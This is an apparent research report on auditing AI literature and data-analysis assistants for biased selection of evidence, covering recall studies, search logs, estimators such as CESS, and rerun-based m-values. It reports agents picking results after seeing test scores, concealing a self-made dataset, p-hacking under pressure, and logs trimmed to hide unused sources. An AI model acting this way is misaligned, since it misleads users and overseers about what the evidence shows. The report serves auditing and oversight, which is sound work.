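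Differences in quality can justify an assistant's choice of which studies to cite. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles that mention the Spanish plume, a weather pattern, and asked for a synthesis. Codex cited 13 of the 18 articles that discuss it in any depth and 14 of the 84 that mention it in passing. The odds of being cited were 13 times as high for the more relevant articles, and a good reviewer would show a similar preference. Likewise, if the best tutoring studies were mostly favourable, a careful assistant would cite more favourable than unfavourable studies.

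Journal prestige isn't an adequate substitute for quality. Gøtzsche cites a study of 458 articles in which those with significant results received twice as many citations as those without, but the difference vanished after the researchers adjusted for the journals' impact factors. If articles get into prestigious journals partly because their results are significant, this adjustment removes some of the bias the comparison is meant to measure. An auditor who adjusts for prestige should report the result both with and without the adjustment.

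### Estimating a pool nobody has counted

All these comparisons assume the auditor has found every study that could have been cited. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count wild animals, estimates how many studies two searches both missed, based on the overlap between their results.

Suppose one search finds 60 eligible studies, another finds 50, and 40 appear in both. The first search found 40 of the second's 50 studies, which suggests that it finds about 80% of what exists. If 60 is 80% of the total, the total is 75. In general,

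estimated total = (found by search A × found by search B) / found by both.

Together, the searches found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different studies, so about five are missing from both.

*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses* (Lau and Golder, 2025) compares the AI research tool Elicit with the searches behind four published reviews, in enough detail to try this on real searches. For a review of the harms of vaping, Elicit found 16 eligible papers and the reviewers found 56, with 14 in common. That implies a total of about 64, six more than the two searches found together. For a review of breast reconstruction, Elicit found 16 and the reviewers found 41, with 12 in common. That implies a total of about 55, ten more than the two searches found. The original breast reconstruction review had found 91% of the 45 known papers, but only about 75% of all eligible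 papers if that estimate is right.

The formula assumes that finding a study in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. Similar searches violate this assumption because they find the same easy-to-find studies and miss the same hard-to-find ones. If another 25 studies were in journals that neither search covered, the two searches would still find 60 and 50 studies, with 40 in common. The estimate would still be 75, but the true total would be 100.

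The Spanish plume test shows how large this error can be. Codex found 42 of the 102 articles and ChatGPT Deep Research found 40, both using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. All five tools together found only 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. Capture-recapture would therefore estimate at most 67 articles, although the true number was 102.

The estimate can also be too high if the two searches overlap too little, as when one covers mainly English-language journals and the other mainly Chinese ones. In practice, searches for the same question tend to miss the same sources, so an auditor should usually treat the estimate as a minimum. It's safer to combine a database search with a different method, such as following reference lists or asking specialists, than to ask two AI assistants that use the same index.

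An auditor could estimate the numbers of favourable and unfavourable studies separately, but if unfavourable studies are harder to find whatever the search method, the auditor will underestimate their number more than the number of favourable ones.

### How much do AI tools miss?

An auditor can use the studies in a published systematic review as the pool of what could have been cited, because the reviewers have already searched for and screened them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026) summarised 18 studies that compared 22 AI search tools with searches designed by people. The median recall was 17% (range 0% to 97%), and the median precision (the share of retrieved records that were relevant) was 7%.

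In *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2025), two reviewers searched for papers on AI in dental implantology and found 23 eligible ones. ChatGPT's deep research mode found 11 of them and invented two more. It took 19 minutes, while the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues report a much better result in *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, presented in November 2026. Their AI workflow reached a mean recall of 95.0% on 888 Cochrane reviews. All eight researchers work for Pfizer or Elicit, which is a reason for some caution. The design also probably made the task easier, because they used each review's title as the query and counted only studies with a DOI, a permanent identifier that older and more obscure papers often lack.

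| Test | Pool | Tool | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 18 studies of search tools | 22 tools | Median 17% |
| Lau and Golder | Four reviews | Elicit, early 2025 | 26 to 69%, mean 39.5% |
| Bencze and colleagues | 23 dental papers | ChatGPT deep research, May 2025 | 47.8% |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | 102 weather articles | Five tools, mid-2026 | 7 to 41% each, 56% together |
| Al Kalbani and colleagues | The same articles | Codex and Claude Code with a library login | 80% and 77% |
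| Tang and colleagues | 888 Cochrane reviews | AI workflow, 2026 | Mean 95.0% |

These figures measure different stages. Tang and colleagues counted what the search retrieved before any screening, while Lau and Golder counted what was left after Elicit had screened its 500 most relevant results. A tool can do well at retrieval and badly later, as in the MetaSyn experiment described earlier.

Across the four reviews Lau and Golder examined, Elicit left out 125 papers that the reviewers had included. It found 34 of these but screened them out. The other 91 were not in its top 500 results, although 76 of them were in Semantic Scholar, the database Elicit searches. Ranking and screening therefore caused more of the omissions than gaps in the database did.

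### Low recall isn't the same as slanted recall

These recall figures don't show whether the missing studies had different results from those the tools found. An assistant that found four of the twenty tutoring studies at random would have a recall of only 20%, but no consistent slant. The average effect in those four studies would typically miss the true value of zero by about 0.1, in either direction. An assistant that found all the favourable studies and none of the others would have a recall of 50%, but would overestimate the effect by 0.2 every time.

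High recall limits how slanted an assistant's selection can be. If half the studies in a pool are favourable and an assistant finds 90% of the pool, favourable studies can make up at most 50/90, or 56%, of what it finds. At 50% recall, they could make up all of it. The low figures in the table therefore allow for a severe slant but don't show that one exists.

Poor searching could plausibly produce a slant. Duyx, Swaen and colleagues (2019) point out in *The strong focus on positive results in abstracts may cause bias* that articles tend to emphasise positive findings in their abstracts, while database searches generally cover only titles, abstracts and keywords. A negative result that appears only in the body of a paper is then hard to find. For the phrase "Spanish plume", Web of Science, which searches those fields, returned 11 results, while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned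 183.

To measure directional loss, researchers would need to label every study in the pool as favourable or unfavourable, including those the tool missed, and compare recall for the two groups. Most recall tests already have the list of missing studies, so this would take much less work than a new experiment. Xiao and colleagues do score direction. Their method predicts it for every document in the pool, then corrects the pool's average using the logged probability that the agent would select each document.

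### When the studies are right and the conclusion is wrong

A summary can cite every study in the pool and still misrepresent the evidence. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) removed the search step by giving models the abstracts or full texts of the relevant studies. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions based on 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome was higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another, and models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient.

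The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the review's answer 62.4% of the time. It was correct 92% of the time when each source study on its own pointed to the review's answer, but only 41% of the time when none did. Reviewers can reasonably reach a conclusion that none of their studies states, such as that several promising trials are too weak to settle the question. The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, and telling them to consider study design and evidence quality didn't correct their lack of scepticism.

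Those models are now old, but later agents have similar trouble. Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, let agents search for themselves and compared their conclusions with those of 268 recent Cochrane reviews. Depending on the system, 45 to 84% of the conclusions contained at least one statement that contradicted the review. They also scored each conclusion from 0 to 1 for how well its facts matched the review and how many of the review's facts it covered. When the agents couldn't access the reviews, the best of the original eight systems scored 0.337 and the newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411, compared with 0.95 for the reviewers' own conclusions.

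Jung and colleagues examined 20 agents' logs more closely and found errors of synthesis in 18, such as overstating very uncertain evidence or inventing effect sizes. Only six had problems with retrieval or the choice of sources. An audit limited to citations would therefore miss many of the errors. These results don't show that the errors favoured one side. Also, the two medical experts who helped validate the scoring agreed only moderately on whether a review supported a statement.

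An auditor can cover some of this gap by checking the claims themselves against the wider literature. In the test portion of the DeepFact benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that 27.0% of the claims lacked support in the literature as a whole, excluding errors they had planted. The share in a complete report may be lower, because they deliberately sampled important and risky claims. The figure also combines contradicted claims with inconclusive ones and doesn't separate claims that had a supporting citation from those that had none, so it doesn't show how often a properly cited claim conflicts with the wider evidence.

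One automated checker searches for relevant documents, asks detailed questions about each one and determines whether the evidence supports the claim. With GPT-4.1, it agreed with the benchmark on 83.4% of claims and cost about $1.16 per claim. Checking claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim but lowered agreement to 76.3%. A long report can have hundreds of claims, so an auditor might reserve the more expensive check for the main conclusions and compare those conclusions with the result of pooling all the evidence that could have been cited.

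## What do search logs reveal that the finished report does not?

A finished report shows that a study is missing, but a search log can show whether the assistant never found the study, found it but didn't open it, or read it and left it out. Commercial assistants' logs are incomplete, though, and they don't show why an assistant left out a study it had read.

### What each entry shows

| Log entry | Selection stage | What an auditor can check |
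|---|---|---|
| Queries | Retrieval | Whether the assistant looked for contrary findings or only reused the user's wording |
| Results shown | Retrieval | Which studies it had a chance to open |
| Documents opened | Opening | Which of those it read, and in what order |
| Final step | Stopping | Whether it ended the search itself or hit a limit |

An auditor can match these log entries to the candidate pool and follow the studies on each side through the search. In the previous section's example, a summary cited seven of the ten favourable tutoring studies and one of the ten others. Suppose the log shows the following counts.

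| | Favourable | Other | Ratio of the shares that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the candidate pool | 10 | 10 | |
| Appeared in the search results | 9 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Opened | 8 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Cited | 7 | 1 | 2.6 |

The three ratios multiply to seven, the summary's overall bias toward favourable studies. The largest loss came after the assistant had opened the studies, so a better search engine would fix only part of the problem. With counts this small, chance could explain the result at any one stage, and a developer would need to combine many logs before deciding what to fix.

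Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined which retrieved evidence agents left unused. They ran six deep research agents on 100 questions chosen to provoke errors, grouped the retrieved passages by meaning, and checked which groups had supported a claim. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones, although the two kinds were almost equally relevant. All six agents showed this difference. They also used less of what they found late in a search, even when it was more relevant.

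A finding repeated on many web pages therefore has an advantage over an equally relevant one that appears on few. This could easily put negative results at a disadvantage, because other authors cite them less often. But Zhan and colleagues didn't label which side each passage supported, so the effect on negative results is a guess.

### Do logs help auditors find flaws?

The best evidence comes from AI systems that do machine-learning research, not from literature reviews. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that turn an idea into a finished paper. They looked for four flaws: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, using misleading metrics, and deciding which result to report after seeing the test scores.

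Deciding which result to report after seeing the results is the practice closest to selective presentation, and both The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory did it. In one experiment, each system chose the best of five research attempts. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so that the attempt with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then picked that attempt 49% of the time, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. The finished paper would show one good result, while the log would list all five attempts.

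To find out how much logs help, Luo and colleagues assembled 200 projects for each flaw, half of which had the flaw. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four flaws | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| False alarms among sound projects | 44.3% | 30.0% |
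| Cases of after-the-fact selection caught | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| False alarms for after-the-fact selection | 25.0% | 27.0% |

With the paper alone, the model did about as well as chance. The logs and code helped a lot, but a 30% false alarm rate is still high. If one project in ten had a flaw, only about 22% of the projects the model flagged would be flawed. The rest would be false alarms that a person would have to rule out.

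The test may also overstate how useful the logs are. When a flaw was rare, the researchers put it into existing projects by hand and, in the case of leaked test data, edited the logs to match, so signs of the flaw were certain to be there. The model also received logs and code together, so the overall figures don't show how much the logs contributed. This matters for literature reviews, which usually have no code to inspect.

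Some of the natural cases are more persuasive. In one run, Agent Laboratory made up a synthetic dataset instead of using the one it was given. The log recorded faster training or prototyping as the reason, but Agent Laboratory didn't disclose the switch in its paper. An assistant that read only part of a literature to save time could leave the same kind of evidence in its log.

Models have trouble finding errors in long logs, even in runs known to have gone wrong. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) tested whether models could mark the harmful steps in real agent runs. Checking each claim against the evidence in the log worked better than simple prompting, but finding the first error remained difficult. The first error matters because errors often grew when agents reused a weakly supported claim as if it were evidence.

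### Estimating what the whole pool supports

An auditor who has scored every document in the pool for evidence direction can just average the scores. With thousands of documents that is a lot of reading. Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), which Xiao and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the average from the documents an assistant opened and a prediction for every document in the pool. The target is

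pool average = Σ(evidence directionᵢ) / N,

where N is the number of documents, all weighted equally.

The average over the opened documents is a poor substitute if the agent prefers one side. Suppose five documents in a pool score +1 and five score −1, and the agent opens a supporting one 80% of the time. On average it sees

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6,

although the pool average is zero.

Inverse weighting corrects this by giving more weight to documents the agent was unlikely to open. At each step, the agent has a 16% chance of opening any given supporting document and a 4% chance of opening any given opposing one. A random choice would give each document 10%. The weights are therefore 10/16 = 0.625 for supporting documents and 10/4 = 2.5 for opposing ones, and the expected average becomes

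0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × (−1) = 0.

CESS applies these weights to prediction errors. Before the search, a separate model predicts the score of every document in the pool. The raw estimate is then

average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual scoreₜ − predicted scoreₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ).

The sum runs over the rounds of the search, with one document opened in each. K is the maximum number of rounds, pₜ is the logged probability of choosing the document opened in round t, and sₜ is the probability that the search reaches round t. If half the searches stop before round three, a prediction error from round three counts double to make up for the searches that ended early.

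If the log records the true probabilities, and every document and round had some chance of being included, the raw estimate is right on average, even when the predictions are bad. Good predictions make the estimate vary less between searches.

The estimate from a single short search can still be far off. Suppose the agent in the example opens four documents and the model predicted zero for everything. There is a 41% chance that all four are supporting, which gives an estimate of 0.625. If two are opposing, the estimate is −0.94. If three are opposing, it is −1.72, which is outside the scale.

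CESS therefore pulls the raw estimate back towards the predictions, a step called shrinkage:

CESS estimate = average prediction + λ × (raw estimate − average prediction),

with anything beyond −1 or +1 cut off. At λ = 0 the opened documents have no influence, and at λ = 1 the correction applies in full. With λ = 0.5, the −0.94 in the example becomes −0.47. The price is that the estimate is no longer guaranteed to be right on average, because it inherits part of any error in the predictions.

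Weighting can't help with documents the agent had no chance of opening, such as papers behind a paywall. For these, Xiao and colleagues replace the single estimate with an interval that allows the unreachable documents to point entirely one way or entirely the other. If a share ρ of the pool is out of reach, the pool average lies between

(1 − ρ) × reachable average − ρ and (1 − ρ) × reachable average + ρ.

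Suppose the reachable documents average +0.3. If 10% of the pool is out of reach, the average for the whole pool could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.37, so the evidence still leans in favour. If 40% is out of reach, the average could be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.58, and the auditor can't tell which way the pool leans.

In a simulation where the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, the intervals contained the true average in all 16,000 cases. This result was nearly guaranteed, because an interval that accounts for that much missing evidence covers about 96% of the scale.

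### How well the correction works

The main test used 200 medical review questions with 3,169 candidate studies. Two models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds with the studies in their original order, with supporting studies first, and with opposing studies first. Each study's score was the probability that it had found a significant increase in the outcome minus the probability that it had found a significant decrease, so the score reflects the direction of the effect but not its size.

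In a second test, Xiao and colleagues ran a public agent, Open Deep Research, on 36 debate claims. They did not change its planning, queries or writing, but replaced its search tool with one that searched a fixed set of documents and logged the selection probabilities. The main analysis used the first two documents from each search.

In the table, error is the average distance from the pool average, on the scale from −1 to +1. Order sensitivity is how far the estimate moves when opposing documents come first instead of supporting ones.

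| Estimate | Error, medical | Order sensitivity, medical | Error, public agent | Order sensitivity, public agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of opened documents | 0.174 | 0.245 | 0.573 | 0.585 |
| Predictions only | 0.257 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| CESS | 0.158 | 0.148 | 0.229 | 0.075 |

On the medical questions, CESS reduced error by 9.2% and order sensitivity by 39.4% compared with the average of the opened documents. With the public agent, it reduced them by 60.1% and 87.2%.

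In the public-agent figures, predictions alone reduced error by 58% without using anything the agent had read, and document order can't affect them. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from having a decent guess about every document in the pool, and little came from the log. The medical test is better evidence that the log helps, because there CESS beat both the predictions and the plain average. But the gain was small, and without shrinkage the correction did slightly worse than no correction.

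Shrinkage can make almost any estimate look stable, so Xiao and colleagues also compared CESS with a simpler shrinkage method. When the two methods had equal error, CESS was less sensitive to order in 10 of 28 comparisons, with no detectable difference in the other 18. But when they were equally sensitive to order, CESS had lower error in only three comparisons and higher error in ten. A separate test, with searches of up to ten rounds, compared CESS with a crude rule that moved the average of the opened documents three-quarters of the way towards the typical answer on other questions. The rule had lower error than CESS (0.243 compared with 0.310) but was more sensitive to order.

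CESS also put the pool on the wrong side, or wrongly called it neutral or not neutral, in 31% of the public-agent runs. That is better than the 49% for the opened documents, but still far too high for an auditor to call a particular report slanted based on one corrected estimate. When the pool has only 20 or 50 studies, scoring them all by hand is safer.

### Why the corrected estimate can't measure the effect of the search

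Suppose a second agent searches the same evenly split pool and opens supporting and opposing documents equally often. The first agent sees an average of 0.6 and the second an average of zero, a difference caused by how they searched. A perfect correction brings both estimates to zero, so anyone comparing the corrected estimates would conclude that the two agents had searched in the same way.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. If an estimate recovers the same pool average whatever the search policy, the expected difference between its estimates for any two policies is zero, so it can't equal the real difference in what the agents read unless that difference is also zero.

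To measure the real difference, they reran the search, varying whether the agent chose the documents or they were drawn at random, and whether the agent decided when to stop or the search always lasted ten rounds. They ran each of the four combinations three times on 200 medical questions with each of two models, for a total of 4,800 runs. Agents that could stop early did so after about five rounds on average.

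The agents' choice of documents had a fairly repeatable effect on the evidence they read. Across the three repeats, the reliability of this effect was about 0.68 for both models, where 1 would mean the effect on each question was always the same. The effect of stopping had a reliability of only about 0.10, so an auditor who stops one search early and sees the evidence shift learns very little about how early stopping usually affects the evidence on that question.

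As the theorem predicts, differences between corrected estimates were a poor guide to the measured effect of document choice. The correlations were 0.27 for OLMo and 0.24 for Qwen. Holding the later queries fixed reduced the correlations to about zero (−0.03 and 0.09).

### What commercial assistants log

CESS needs the probability of each selection, and the logs that OpenAI and Anthropic's *Web search tool* describe don't include it. More disclosure alone wouldn't supply it, because an ordinary assistant doesn't calculate these probabilities when it decides to open a page. In the public-agent test, they came from a search tool the researchers had built for the purpose.

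An auditor could estimate the probabilities from repeated runs or from features such as a document's rank. In one of the simulations by Xiao and colleagues, probabilities estimated from rank-related features gave almost the same error as the exact ones. But those same features governed the simulated choices, and nobody knows which features govern a commercial model's choices.

The ordinary entries are still useful, with some gaps:

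- OpenAI records searches, opened pages and searches within a page. It usually includes the queries, but not always. Developers can also request a list of sources, which is often longer than the list of citations. The documentation describes these both as all the addresses retrieved and as the ones the model consulted, so an auditor can't be sure that the list includes results the model saw and ignored.
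- Anthropic returns the queries and the address, title and age of each result, but encrypts the page content. The auditor has to fetch the page again and hope it hasn't changed. In newer versions, Claude can write code that filters the results before it reads them, which adds another stage where evidence can drop out. One setting removes those search results from the response, so anyone planning an audit should leave it off.
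- Google's *Gemini Deep Research agent* can return summaries of its thinking. It can also propose a research plan for the user to approve before it starts, which gives the auditor something to compare the search with.

It is harder to interpret why an agent stopped searching. OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to its older research models, explains that developers can cap the number of tool calls. An agent that reached the cap may have been about to look for counterevidence, so the auditor needs to know the cap as well as the last step. The guide also says OpenAI can store the search records for 30 days, after which an auditor who hasn't saved a copy may have nothing to inspect.

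A log may also be incomplete in ways that make an assistant look good. In *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. The median answer from Perplexity's Sonar models had ten pages in its log and cited five. For OpenAI's GPT-4o models, the median was two pages logged and two cited, so the models appeared to cite everything they read. But 7% of GPT-4o's citations were to pages that weren't in its log, and limited testing of the ordinary chat interface showed far more visits. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trimmed the logs to little more than the cited pages. An auditor who trusted such a log would see no sign that the model had left out anything it read.

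They propose a standard log that gives every retrieved page a permanent identifier and a relevance score, so that outsiders can compare the pages a model cited with those it ignored. The log would be enough to build the stage-by-stage table of tutoring studies once someone added the direction of each study's evidence. It wouldn't supply the selection probabilities, because a relevance score measures how well a page matched the query, not how likely the model was to open it.

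Even with a complete log, the auditor needs a candidate pool. The auditor can assemble the pool first and connect the assistant to a private search tool that covers only those documents, which OpenAI allows. The auditor then controls the order of the results and knows exactly what the assistant saw. But the assistant may search a small, tidy collection differently from the open web.

The hardest omission to explain is a study that the assistant opened but didn't cite. The assistant may have judged the study weak, found another paper that made the same point, run out of space, or dropped the result because it undermined its conclusion. The log would look the same in all four cases. Records of the model's reasoning might help distinguish them. However, *SearchAuditor* (2026), a benchmark for models that audit failed searches, includes only open-weight models with visible reasoning and leaves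 hidden reasoning to future work.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that a list of actions isn't enough, and that research agents should link each key claim to specific evidence and show any contradictions. If an assistant had to name the sources against each of its main conclusions, an auditor could compare that list with the pages recorded in its log. The auditor could then easily spot an unfavourable study that the assistant had opened but left out of the report, whatever the reason for the omission.

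## What does running the same question many times reveal?

Rerunning an assistant on the same question shows which other reports it might have written, whereas a search log shows only how it arrived at one. An auditor can use reruns to tell whether the report in question is typical. Reruns take few resources, but a slant that appears in every run will look normal, so the auditor still needs a candidate pool.

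### How much do the runs differ?

Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times on one day. They compared each pair of reports using

overlap = items in both reports / items in either report.

The median overlap between the web addresses cited in two reports was just over 0.01. A typical report cited 79 addresses, so two reports shared about two. The overlap was higher, at 0.12, for names, such as those of companies, products and hacking groups, but even the tenth report added many new ones.

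These figures come from one system and one question. Two web addresses for the same paper also count as different sources. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) compared whole websites instead of single pages and found overlaps of about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity.

Much of the variation seems to come from the search. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems sort papers into a classification. Scores barely changed over three runs when the models received a fixed set of papers, but varied more when agents had to find the papers themselves. According to *DR Tulu* (2025), the same search engine query returned noticeably different results within a short interval, and the results diverged further after a week. An auditor should therefore rerun the question soon after the original report and record the dates.

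### Same data, opposite conclusions

None of these comparisons measured whether the runs supported different conclusions. The best evidence on that comes from data analysis. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave AI agents four disputed questions about the effects of immigration on public support for welfare programmes, of coffee on health, of social media on teenagers' mental health, and of the balance between two groups of gut bacteria on body mass index.

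Each question had two opposing personas, each a short description of a scientist with a particular belief. Twenty agents worked on each question under each persona, producing 160 reports in total. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and those working on the same question had the same data. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 as its finding.

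No prompt included a request for a particular result, and every persona ended with an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. But the prompts applied more pressure than a passing mention of a belief would. In the immigration prompts, for instance, the personas approached analysis from their own perspective, and each round began with a reminder of it.

On immigration, the researchers compared the agents with 42 human teams that had analysed the same survey. The average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The gap between agents with opposing personas was 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures, which broke any real link with welfare attitudes, a gap of 0.008 remained, so the agents' choices were enough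 to produce a disagreement from data that contained no effect. Opposing personas also reached different conclusions on the other three questions.

Most of the individual reports passed review. GPT-5.4 checked all 160 for major errors of method and passed 137 (86%). The gaps above include only those 137. Reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training then assessed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, and 31 passed by majority vote. These reviewers often disagreed, so their approval is modest evidence that an analysis was sound. GPT-5.4 passed reports from opposing personas at similar rates, so removing the reports it failed didn't remove the slant.

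According to the logs, agents with opposing personas got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap between their results grew over the following rounds as they tried different kinds of analysis, and it grew again when each agent chose which result to report.

In one example, two agents found almost the same small negative link between immigration and welfare support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support. The pro-immigration agent added controls for other differences between countries that might have distorted the result. Either response is defensible. A literature assistant could similarly look for weaknesses only in studies with unwelcome results, and every criticism could be correct.

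### How unusual is a reported result?

Miao and colleagues propose a measure called the m-value, which is small when a reported result is extreme compared with the results of other defensible analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as low, share with a result at least as high).

They estimate it with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. Run 20 agents with each of two opposing personas and 20 with no stated belief.
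2. Log every analysis they try, about 6,000 in the immigration study.
3. Discard those that fail a review for major errors, which left 4,392.
4. Find where the reported result falls among the rest.

This cost about $100. Of the remaining analyses, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as a typical analysis's own 95% interval, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of survey respondents did.

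The researchers then calculated m-values for 897 analyses by the human teams. If the teams had reported typical analyses, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, and 1.8% had an m-value below 0.01. Among statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant results. Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents hadn't tried, so some may have low m-values only because the reference set lacked similar analyses.

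An m-value can also miss ordinary cherry-picking. Suppose one run in five supports the conclusion a user wants, and the user publishes only that run. Its m-value would be about 2 × 0.2 = 0.40, which looks unremarkable. The auditor should therefore publish the whole distribution, so readers can see that four runs in five didn't support the conclusion.

How unusual a result looks also depends on the reference runs it is compared with. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration persona to those runs could make a strongly negative result look ordinary, even though the result and the data were unchanged. Changing the model made less difference when Miao and colleagues rebuilt the reference set with GPT-5.4. The human analyses stayed in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93.

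### Do newer models still select?

In November 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues reran the immigration experiment with a corrected data file. With Sonnet 4.6, they got much the same result as before. Of the 18 anti-immigration agents, 13 reported a significant negative effect, and 9 of the 19 pro-immigration agents reported a significant positive one. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent reported a significant result that supported its persona's position.

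The newer models still responded to other kinds of pressure. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, then asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". A sound test chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of cases, Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1 Sol in 88% and GPT-6 Luna in 98%.

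They also tested whether an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result, this time by changing the data while keeping the prompt fixed. The data came from Card and Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages in fast-food restaurants, and the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding. After Luna had chosen an analysis, the researchers ran it again on 3,000 random subsets of the restaurants. It chose the same analysis in 12.6% of the subsets where that analysis gave at least as strong a result as before, and in 7.2% of the others. They summarise this as

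selection multiplier = chance of choosing the analysis when its result is strong / overall chance of choosing it.

Luna's multiplier was 1.72 and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 1.98. Sonnet 5.5's was almost exactly 1, so its choice didn't seem to depend on the result. In its run on the full data, it wrote that it had looked at about 30 results and had deliberately not led with the strongest. It mentioned Card and Krueger's paper in 18.7% of its logs, but disguising the data barely changed its multiplier. Since Sonnet 5.5 often reported false findings in the simulated trials, this may not carry over to other tasks.

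All these prompts asked for something striking. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead asked agents to write a conference-quality paper on a research question. They took the questions from two unpublished AI papers and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. In a survey beforehand, seven of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to p-hack or cherry-pick. The agents began with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result when it worked on one of the questions.

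The negative results rested on weak tests. One agent tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in its data, then concluded that no such method would work. An author of the original paper called this "a huge leap". A literature assistant with the same habit could understate the evidence for a claim, so an audit should look for slant both for and against a claim. With only five runs on two questions, it isn't clear how common this habit is.

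### From datasets to literatures

In a literature review, the choice of papers can have as much influence as the choice of statistical model. Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, collected 280 papers on how food systems become more sustainable. Claude picked 31 as the most relevant, and two researchers picked their own 31. Only six papers were on both lists. Claude then used the same prompt to write a review of each set.

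The review of Claude's selection was mainstream and politically neutral. It centred on the field's best-known theory, in which innovations develop in protected niches before they change the wider system. The review of the researchers' selection was critical, emphasised power and colonial history, and listed objections to the mainstream theory without explaining it. The prompt had asked for neither approach.

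The first review also recommended future research on power and the experiences of the Global South. The second showed that researchers had already studied both extensively. Someone who read only the first would have thought this research was missing from the literature, when Claude had left it out of the review.

Claude left out of its review 11 of the 31 papers the researchers had selected. One researcher spent eight hours identifying the gaps and adding the missing work.

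Feedback added another slant. After one researcher showed Claude an edited version with some critical passages and asked for improvements, its drafts became steadily more radical until the researcher asked it to tone them down. An auditor should therefore start every rerun in a new session so that earlier feedback can't influence it.

Lahlou and colleagues compared only one initial review from each set of papers. Ten reviews from each set would have shown how much of the difference came from the papers and how much from chance. But the critical review drew on more papers from outside the mainstream Western research community, so the selection of papers probably explains much of the difference.

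### How to rerun a review

An auditor could adapt the approach to literature reviews as follows:

1. File a dated protocol with the question, eligibility rules, scoring scale and number of runs.
2. Run the assistant at least 39 times on a neutral version of the question.
3. Repeat with the user's own wording, with the question reversed, as in the bottled water example, and with models from other companies.
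4. Mix the audited report in with the others, remove any clues to the model or wording, and have two assessors score the direction of each conclusion from −1 to +1.
5. Publish the distribution of scores, the audited report's place in it, and any eligible studies that most runs cited but the report left out.

The minimum of 39 comes from a simple calculation. If the audited report were just another run, its chance of having either the highest or the lowest score would be

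2 / (number of reruns + 1).

With ten reruns, the original report has an 18% chance of giving the highest or lowest result by luck alone, so even the most extreme report wouldn't be very surprising. With 39 reruns, the chance is 5%. Miao and colleagues got about 100 analyses from each run, but a review assistant usually produces one report at a time. At the $1.50 per run that AutoSynthesis cost, 39 reruns would come to about $59, though the assessors' time would probably cost more.

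The auditor should keep the results for each wording separate. Combining them would widen the distribution and make almost any report look typical. Separate results can also help explain a slant. If a report is extreme among the neutral runs but ordinary among runs with the user's wording, the wording probably caused the slant.

### When every run leans the same way

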